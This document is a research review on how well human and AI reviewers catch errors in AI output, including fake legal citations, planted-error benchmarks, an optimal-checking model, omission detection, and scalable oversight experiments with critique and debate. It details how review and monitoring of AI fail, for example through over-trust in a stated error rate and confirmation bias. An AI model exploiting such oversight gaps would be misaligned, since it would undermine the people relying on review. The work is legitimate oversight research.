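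Other researchers explain the misses differently. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they correct many of the resulting misses when given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 members of the public. The cause matters for remedies because a chance to go back helps someone who answered too fast, but probably not someone whose mind wandered and who never noticed the target.

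Many remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they haven't looked at. Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted targets and told people whether they had found them. People then found more of the real targets, but the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A firm that planted invented cases in its drafts might therefore get better at catching those without getting better at catching misquotations.

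Kunar and colleagues tested something closer to a lawyer's signature by having participants sign a pledge to do their best. The pledge reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the mammogram task did reduce misses. The researchers falsely told another group that it was missing around 40% of the cancers. That group then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, so it had become more willing to report cancer but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. None of the participants were trained to read mammograms.

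### How long to check

None of this shows that checking less is a mistake. If errors are rare and cheap, spending an hour on each draft would be foolish. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a reviewer should check, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed in the 1940s and 1950s for finding hidden targets, at first for the US Navy. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *q*, the share of drafts that contain an error
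- *k*, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- *R*, the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found
- *c*, the minutes an error costs later if it gets through, whoever has to spend them

The reviewer has the same chance of finding an error in each minute of looking, so the chance of not having found it after *V* minutes is *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. If *k* is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes and 86% within ten.

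One more minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is *q* × *e*^(−*V*/*k*). The chance of finding such an error in the next minute is about 1/*k*, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. So the reviewer should continue as long as

*q* × *e*^(−*V*/*k*) × (*c* − *R*) / *k* > 1.

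At the start *V* is zero, so checking is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *k*/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, so an error that gets through means ten hours lost. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer should check an AI system's drafts if more than about 0.85% of them contain errors, and otherwise skip the check.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*q*/threshold). The reviewer stops when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%, however high it was at the start. The escape rate is therefore 0.85% for every AI system that is worth checking:

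| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Lijo's main result is that improving the AI system speeds up the work without reducing errors in the final documents, because the reviewer responds by checking less. Errors fall only once the system is so reliable that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

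The table also shows why a low catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. The reviewer in the fourth row misses 85% of the errors but is still acting sensibly, given the effort of checking and the harm from missed errors. To judge a reviewer, we also need to know how common the errors were and how much harm they did.

Making errors easier to find produces cleaner work. If *k* falls from five minutes to one, the threshold and the escape rate both fall to 0.17%. Higher stakes also help, since doubling *c* roughly halves the escape rate. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer counts the whole loss from an error, and in court much of it falls on the judge, the opponent and the client. A lawyer who counts only 60 of the 600 minutes has a threshold of 5/50, or 10%, and so won't check drafts from an AI system that makes an error in one out of twelve.

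The threshold is also higher when errors are harder to find. If finding one takes an hour on average, the threshold is about 10%, even for a reviewer who counts every loss. An error would have to cause a loss of about 118 hours for the threshold to return to 0.85%. Careful review for hard-to-find errors can therefore be worthwhile only when a mistake causes very large losses.

For simplicity, Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that every repair works, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The constant escape rate also depends on each minute of checking having the same chance of finding an error, and on the reviewer deciding in advance how long to check. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty and 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more errors get through when the AI system is better.

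### Too much trust

So far the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose instead that the reviewer believes the AI system makes a tenth as many errors as it really does. If the true rate is above 8.5%, this reviewer still checks, but spends about 12 minutes less per draft on checking and repairs. Errors get through in about 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The extra errors take up about 46 minutes per draft later on, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If the true rate is between 0.85% and 8.5%, the reviewer doesn't check at all.

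Timing only the reviewer would show a gain of 12 minutes. The loss appears later and often falls on somebody else, so the reviewer and the employer may both miss it. Too little trust causes a much smaller loss. A reviewer who believes the AI system makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about seven minutes per draft.

To be 95% confident that an AI system's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Even then, the result may not hold for the next version. Liu and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT rose from 1.23% bad citations in mid-2024 to 6.57% in late 2025. A lawyer who had correctly judged the 2024 version, and assumed that later ones would be at least as good, would have underestimated the 2025 version's rate of bad citations by a factor of about five.

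### AI reviewers with false information

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies' filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. With those values, checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error.

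In the first 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more when the rate was higher, as the theory predicts, but in 96% of the reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, while at 10% and above it always checked everything.

In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Skipping those lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief and cost 135 at the stated prices.

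The extra errors all occurred because the reviewer didn't look up the relevant lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Lijo also tried instructing the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

The reviewer did what its instructions implied, since full checking isn't worthwhile at a 3% error rate. The test shows how badly a false error rate can mislead a reviewer that checks only when the calculation favors it. It doesn't show that people would react the same way, because Lijo tested a single AI model and gave it explicit costs that a human reviewer rarely has. The pattern does resemble the court cases, in which lawyers mostly admitted that they hadn't looked up the citations at all.

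Review can also be a waste. In another part of the study, a cheaper AI model drafted 20 briefs with no planted errors, and the reviewer checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and that model made no errors either.

### Twenty citations at a minute each

An existence check is simpler than the search in Lijo's model because it has a definite end. A lawyer who has looked up all 20 citations in a brief has none left to check. So the lawyer only has to decide whether the full check is worth the effort.

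At one minute per citation and $300 an hour, checking 20 citations costs $100. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being fake, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a draft has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9343^20). The check is worth its cost if filing a draft with a fake costs the lawyer more than about $135 on average ($100/0.74).

That average includes the fakes that nobody notices. If an invented case has a one in ten chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty has to be ten times as high to justify the same check:

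| Share of citations that are fake | Chance of at least one fake in 20 | Average loss at which checking pays | Penalty needed if one in ten leads to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 74% | $135 | $1,350 |
| 1.23% | 22% | $455 | $4,550 |
| 0.1% | 2% | $5,050 | $50,500 |

Bloomberg Government quotes a New York opinion in which Judge Dunst put the usual range of sanctions at $1,500 to $5,000, and reports that courts now ask for thousands more. If 6.57% of citations are fake, a $5,000 penalty justifies the check even when only about 3% of the lawyers who file a fake are penalized. If 0.1% are fake, the same penalty doesn't quite justify the check, even when every lawyer who files a fake is penalized.

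So lawyers who used an AI system as unreliable as GPT-5.1 without checking were probably making a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Too much trust in the system can explain that mistake. If a lawyer expects a one in ten chance of a $5,000 penalty, the average loss is $500, and at the true rate of 6.57% checking is clearly worthwhile. If the lawyer believes the rate is a tenth of that, with the same penalty and cost of checking, the average loss would have to exceed about $810 for checking to be worthwhile, so skipping it looks sensible.

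The example leaves out several things that would change the numbers:

- It treats the errors as independent. If fakes tend to cluster in a few drafts, fewer than 74% of drafts contain one, and checking is worth less.
- It assumes that a lookup takes a minute and always gives the right answer, which is least true of invented cases.
- It leaves out the repair. If replacing a fake takes an hour, the average loss has to be $300 higher in every row of the table before checking pays.
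- It leaves out most of what a sanctioned lawyer loses, including clients and reputation.

The largest omission is probably the losses a lawyer faces if caught. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court imposed a $15,500 sanction, struck out the summary judgment briefing and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Their out-of-state lawyer also had to pay more than $80,000 of the other side's fees, and the local lawyer more than $14,000. A lawyer who expected losses on that scale would have reason to check even at a fake rate of 0.1%, provided the chance of getting caught was high enough.

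Cheaper checking has a similar effect. If software looks up every citation in the brief and the lawyer needs only two minutes to read the results, the check costs $10. At a 0.1% fake rate, checking then pays once the average loss exceeds about $505. Such tools could keep checking for invented cases worthwhile long after AI systems become much more reliable.

### More drafts than hours

The $100 figure also holds only if the lawyer can always find another 20 minutes. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers what happens when reviewers run out of time. If *V* is now the number of documents that need review, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some documents go unreviewed or each gets less attention, however conscientious the reviewers are.

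Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while reviewers' capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. Hiring more reviewers only delays this. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity once delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito calls the capacity constraint a hypothesis and has not measured it in any institution. Also, no workload can grow 30% a year forever.

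The number of legal briefs and the time needed to check each one may both be rising. AI makes drafting cheaper, which encourages people to file more. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the typical case from one GPT-4o version. Less famous cases may suit an argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know them and so has to spend more time reading them.

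## Benchmarks and experiments: errors harder to check than an invented case

Looking up every citation in a brief exposes the invented cases and the mismatched names. The other errors that Liu and colleagues describe (wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings) take longer to find, because someone has to check whether each source supports what the brief says about it.

The hardest error to find is the omission of an important authority from a brief, because the lawyer has to research the question again to notice it. *From Process to Evidence* reports that a New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring controlling appellate decisions, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

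### Planted errors in court briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to test how well AI systems find different kinds of citation errors. They took 1,000 of these from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They altered quotations by having a language model replace a word or two with synonyms, and misstated holdings by having it rewrite the claim so that the cited case no longer supported it.

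The other 300 excerpts are statements by older language models about what a real case decided. The dataset's original labels counted 115 of them as sound because the model had given two consistent answers. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw, they found only 42 correct. At least 73 of the consistent answers were therefore wrong, which is a good reason not to treat a model's consistency as a support check.

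Liu and colleagues then ran several AI models as agents on 390 of the excerpts. An agent could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the web, or opening an opinion and searching its text. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8.

| Error | What a check requires | GPT-5 found | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found |
|---|---|---|---|
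| Invented case | A lookup | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | A lookup and a comparison of names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | The opinion with official page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | Reading the opinion | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Omitted authority | Researching the question afresh | Not tested | Not tested |

The perfect score on invented cases makes GPT-5 look a little better than it should, because Liu and colleagues invented cases by citing series of law reports that don't exist. The fake *Varghese* citation used a real series and led to another case. But GPT-5 also found every mismatched name, an error closer to the one in *Varghese*.

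Five of the six systems had the most trouble with wrong page numbers. In an earlier summary of the work, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught 97.1% of mismatched names but only 18.2% of wrong pages. The paper now gives 100% and 52.8%, but the gap has the same explanation. Commercial publishers supply the official page numbers, and free databases often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A lawyer with Westlaw can see the page numbers and would find this check fairly easy, so the table doesn't rank the errors by how hard they are for people to catch.

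Even with the text in hand, a checker has to decide what the court meant to tell whether a holding is misstated. Making the answer key also took some judgement. A second expert reviewed 40 of the misstated holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels, and the rest were borderline. A misstated holding also matters more than most wrong page numbers, because a court that relies on it may decide the case wrongly.

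GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the planted errors when it could search for sources, and 58.2% when it had only the excerpt. More than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined occurred because the agent ran out of steps. The median excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000.

The benchmark shows that current software catches nearly all invented cases but misses a noticeable share of misstated holdings. It had no human reviewers, so it does not show how many of either error a lawyer would catch.

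### What the false alarms cost

GPT-5 found so many errors partly because it flagged so much. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. The figure was 76.1% for Claude Code, but Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors.

Some false alarms had the same cause as the trouble with page numbers. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener doesn't list. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as hallucinated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds. GPT-5 did better because it often looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion that cited the same case.

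The share of correct flags would be lower in ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. Suppose a brief had 20 citations, only one of which contained an error, and each flag concerned one citation. If GPT-5 flagged sound citations as often as it did in the test, it would raise about eight false flags. Claude Code would raise about one, but would miss the real error more than a third of the time.

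Somebody has to check each flag, and for a suspected misstatement that means reading the opinion. Eight false flags could take a lawyer most of a day. That is still less work than reading all 20 opinions, so the software helps a lawyer who would otherwise have read them all, but it adds work for one who would have read none.

Some of the agent's flags that first looked false were correct. It found more than ten mistakes lawyers had made in the original briefs, including misspelled case names, and Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key.

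### What the test of eight ChatGPT models left out

Liu and colleagues measured error rates for eight successive ChatGPT models, but only for the two errors that a lookup exposes. They collected court filings that contained hallucinated citations, worked out what prompts could have produced those citations, and gave the prompts to each model. The models produced more than 8,000 citations.

The rise in bad citations from the best GPT-4o release to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). But a model could improve on this measure while misstating more holdings, or the reverse, which is why Liu and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

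Other evidence suggests that errors that are harder to check are common. *From Process to Evidence* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The tools have changed since then, and a wrong answer isn't the same as a bad citation. Still, these tools were built to search real case law, which makes invented cases less likely but doesn't stop a model from misreading a real one. In Charlotin's database, more than two in five matters involve a real authority that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

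### Misrepresented sources in scientific papers

Newer models have the same difficulty with scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some misrepresented a cited paper, from slightly misquoting a measurement to reversing a conclusion. Others were mistakes in numbers or mathematics, or general problems such as an abstract that contradicted the text.

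The researchers tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which always fetches the cited papers and compares them with the claims. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.7, asked only to write a referee report, found 9.3%. The same model found 55.8% of the numerical errors, which a reviewer can often detect by comparing numbers within the paper. Claude Code, which could write and run programs to check the numbers, found 91.1% of the numerical errors.

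In machine learning, fetching the sources gave no clear advantage. Skepthical found 53.3% of the misrepresented citations, while three systems that did not have to fetch the papers found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew that literature better. If so, an AI reviewer without the sources does worst on obscure papers, which a human reviewer is also least likely to know.

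Even when given the cited papers, Skepthical missed about half of the misrepresentations in both fields. Chanda's physicians similarly read the highlighted passages and still saw support that wasn't there. A reviewer can confirm that a source exists by finding it, but can still misjudge whether it supports the claim after reading the right page.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

Fox and colleagues tested omissions directly. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 of the copies, they deleted a fact established in the consultation transcript, such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, they added or changed something. An AI judge then read the transcript and scored each note.

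The main measure is the probability that the judge gives the faulty copy a lower score than the sound one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, which scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice a judge sees a single note, without a complete version to compare it with. The version of the judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags are very weak evidence of an omission.

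Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text to look up. Asking the judge to consider completeness, asking it eight times, and having software search for a better prompt made little difference. It helped to change the task so that the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one.

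The researchers built two versions of this. The first listed and checked in separate steps. It caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. The second did everything in a single prompt and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. It caught more of the faulty notes, 36.9%, but still missed nearly two thirds of them. Both versions also failed when a fact appeared twice in a note and the researchers had deleted only one mention.

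The weak results for ordinary judges may partly reflect limits on reasoning and answer length. Fox and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning and with short answers, as companies often do to save money. With a prompt that told the model to list the facts first, the score on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67 when the model had room to reason. A Gemini model also did better on single notes than the GPT model used in the main tests, so the near-chance results don't establish a fixed limit on AI judges.

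In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found the same weakness in reviews of research papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The AI models caught nearly all the errors in his first set, so he had to delete information to make the test hard enough. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71 of the 100 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

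The seven errors that nobody found were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system flagged the omission.

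Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the seven can't be turned into a catch rate for omissions. He used an AI model to match review comments to errors and checked only some of the results. He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and the other 441 may include comments on real flaws in the original papers as well as false alarms.

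Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. But the physicians and Fox's judges could compare the text with a complete source, while a lawyer has no complete list of the authorities a brief should cite.

### Reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge

A competent lawyer with enough time can settle whether a case supports a claim. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two scalable oversight studies with people who couldn't settle the questions from their own knowledge.

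The researchers used questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people know. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew little about the subjects, and the researchers told them that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Half also read an argument for each of the two answers before the discussion. The participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after the discussion, but they would have got 75% by accepting the AI system's answer every time.

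The average doesn't show how participants did on the questions that matter most for oversight, those the AI system answered wrongly. Each participant had one such question, which made 192 chances to catch an error. They reached the right answer in 72 of these cases (38%), fewer than they would have by flipping a coin. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that such questioning will work on more capable systems, which may be consistent even when they are wrong.

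Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. It did help on the questions the AI system got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, but it is a reason to take debate seriously.

The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. On a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of *klaku*, the word for crying.

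The guidance didn't help. Freelancers who received it got 73% right and the others got 74%, while accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given both groups 75%. A separate group of ten people who never saw those answers also got 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers in the main study, though two others did worse than nearly all of them.

Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer with a wrong conclusion can contain many true statements. Someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, although none of them proves it. A lawyer could make the same mistake after confirming that every case in a brief exists.

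Money made little visible difference to accuracy. The later recruits could earn $15 for each right answer, far more than in the experiments on incentives, but those without the guidance got 74% right, the same as the earlier recruits. The researchers had also changed the instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

The quality of the help may also have contributed to the poor result. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Better questions might have helped, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the freelancers had the internet, hours of paid time and a warning that the AI system could be wrong, and they still did no better than people who accept everything.

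### How critique and debate are meant to help

Researchers have proposed using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. One method is critique:

1. A model produces an answer.
2. The same model or another one lists possible flaws in it.
3. A person checks each supposed flaw and decides whether to accept the answer.

A critic should help when checking a specific objection is easier than discovering it. A reader who would never notice a misstated holding on page 40 can check that page once a critic points to it. The method fails if the critic overlooks the flaw, or if it raises so many false objections that the reader stops checking them. In Tufano's experiment, developers given a ChatGPT code review mostly looked at the code it flagged, and they found no more of the serious faults than developers without one.

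Debate adds an opponent:

1. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to the same question.
2. Each argues for its answer.
3. Each then reads what the other wrote and responds, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A person who doesn't know the answer reads the exchange and picks a side.

The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If one side misquotes a source, the other can point to the sentence, and the judge only has to check that sentence. For this to work, true arguments have to persuade people more often than false ones, and only experiments can show whether they do.

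Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and the early experiments gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that, when the debaters had no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

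A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had seemed to show that people could do well with much less, because participants who chatted with a model beat both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They think people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

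### Debates about COVID-19 and obscure technology

Two recent experiments with human judges compared debate with a single adviser. In both, the adviser argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Participants gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and answered again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, and participants could question the systems.

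Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate mostly helped people keep right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. For sceptics, debate's advantage in final accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In five experiments with 507 people, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

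With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started below chance, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering a bad first guess. The final scores were nine points apart, but judging by the percentages, each group probably had only 80 to 90 people, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote.

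AI judges benefited from debate less reliably than people did. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. So the benefit for people doesn't automatically carry over when one AI model judges others, which is cheaper.

### Debate compared with accepting the answer

These experiments favour debate in one respect, because the adviser was wrong about half the time, while the AI systems people use are usually right. Recchia and colleagues argue that the fairer comparison is with an adviser that gives its own answer. They knew of no published test in which people helped by a method like debate had beaten people who saw only a modern model's own answer.

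Rahman and colleagues' participants ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. As a rough estimate, if people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more often, their accuracy would reach debate's 70.1% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Above that level, the single adviser would give better results on average.

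| | Right when the AI system was right | Right when the AI system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | About 82% | 38% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 84% | 37% |

The estimate is crude, because people would probably trust an adviser more if it were more accurate. That would raise the number in the left column and lower the one in the right.

Carro and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2 chose the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. People who read debates were right 57.6% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying GPT-5.2's answers.

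But someone who copies an AI system's answers catches none of its errors. That may be good enough for a person who only wants to know about supersonic aircraft. For a reviewer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes, success should be measured by the column on the right, not by average accuracy. It would be useful to know how much debate raises that figure when the AI system has made its own mistake rather than being assigned a falsehood to defend. The closest evidence here is Recchia and colleagues' exploratory result that reading both arguments helped when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but it comes from an old model and one question per person.

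*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. When participants used the usual record of those steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

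*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight methods in production. A company could be using them without saying so, but there is no public record of how they perform outside an experiment.

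## Does failure on easy errors predict failure on hard ones?

Many people read the invented citations in court filings as a warning about AI systems whose mistakes will be harder to find. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. Trained professionals with a lot to lose have signed documents that contained invented citations.
2. A lookup of about a minute would have exposed each one.
3. So human review sometimes lets through errors that are easy to find, even when reviewers have the skill and a reason to look.
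4. Errors that take more time, skill or knowledge to find are at least as likely to get past a reviewer.
5. Many uses of AI depend on reviewers to catch these harder errors.
6. So human review is a weak safeguard for those uses.

The first two steps are well documented, except in the case of some lawyers who lacked a good database. The fifth is plausible too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 AI systems in use relied primarily on human evaluation.

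The other steps are open to doubt. Review that sometimes misses an easy error may still catch nearly all easy errors. People may also check difficult or important work more carefully than they check citations, in which case the fourth step could be false.

### Who accepts the argument and who doesn't

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, makes the boldest version of this argument. It calls the Sullivan & Cromwell motion "the proof" that oversight has failed, and argues that if lawyers that good can't catch AI errors, "no review process built on human cognition can". But lawyers at Boies Schiller found the errors in the motion, so human review can catch at least some AI errors.

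An earlier post on the platform, Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, treats all 42 corrections as AI errors in one motion, though half of them concerned other filings. It also assumes that several reviewers read the citations and found them convincing, but the firm's letter leaves open whether the reviewers opened the cited cases. Its author is also developing ATLAS, a technique for altering a model's internal state before it writes, and so has an interest in concluding that review can't work.

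Naito makes a narrower claim, that judging the content of AI output "fails even when it is performed by qualified people". The evidence includes *Mata*, the Georgia divorce order in *Shahid*, and invented references that passed peer review. *Mata* is an odd example, though, because Naito limits the analysis to work that no mechanical check can verify, and a database lookup settles whether a case exists. LoDuca also signed the March filing without having opened *Varghese*, so he hadn't judged its content at all.

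Others draw a milder conclusion. An article on LexBlog calls the human reviewer in *Mata* the safeguard that failed, but still says human oversight is essential. Marks & Clerk's *Humans in the loop won't fix AI hallucinations* recommends honesty about the limits of oversight, more automated checking, and saving people's attention for the riskiest output.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) comes closest to rejecting this inference. It describes the AI fault in these cases as the trigger for a deeper "human ethical failure". Schwartz and LoDuca, for example, vouched for fake cases when the court questioned them. On this view, the cases are examples of misconduct and provide little evidence about honest reviewers.

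In Above the Law's *Has AI Managed To Make Lawyers Even Dumber?*, Joe Patrice moves away from a similar view. He recalls that the site first treated *Mata* as a fundamentally human problem. By late 2025, after two more years of such cases, he was unsure whether AI was exposing lawyers who were already careless or changing the work in ways that made more lawyers careless.

The distinction matters more for deciding whom to punish than for deciding how far to rely on review. A safeguard that works only when people are conscientious fails whenever they aren't, and an organisation needs to know how often that happens.

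### A record of failures

Courts see the invented citations that lawyers filed, not the ones they deleted from their drafts, so the court record is compatible with both very good and very poor review. It therefore cannot show on its own that lawyers usually miss invented citations.

Authors, peer reviewers and editors removed about 15% of the hallucinated references in a set of biology preprints, while the senior radiologists in Gertz's study, who were looking for errors, caught 89%. These rates differ too much to assume either would hold for a new task, but they make it hard to believe that review is reliably good and the court cases are rare exceptions.

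### Most of the lawyers didn't look

Most of the lawyers who explained themselves admitted that they hadn't looked up the citations. A reviewer's catch rate is *a* × *s*, where *a* is the chance that the reviewer checks for an error and *s* is the chance that a check finds it. When the error is an invented case and the reviewer has a good legal database, *s* is close to 1, so the catch rate depends almost entirely on *a*. The admissions are therefore evidence about *a*, but they provide almost no evidence about *s* for a harder error, such as a misstated holding.

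The task the lawyers failed also did not test their legal ability. Berman quotes an Oregon appeals court, which wrote in April 2026 that cite checking "is not the type of work that requires a law degree".

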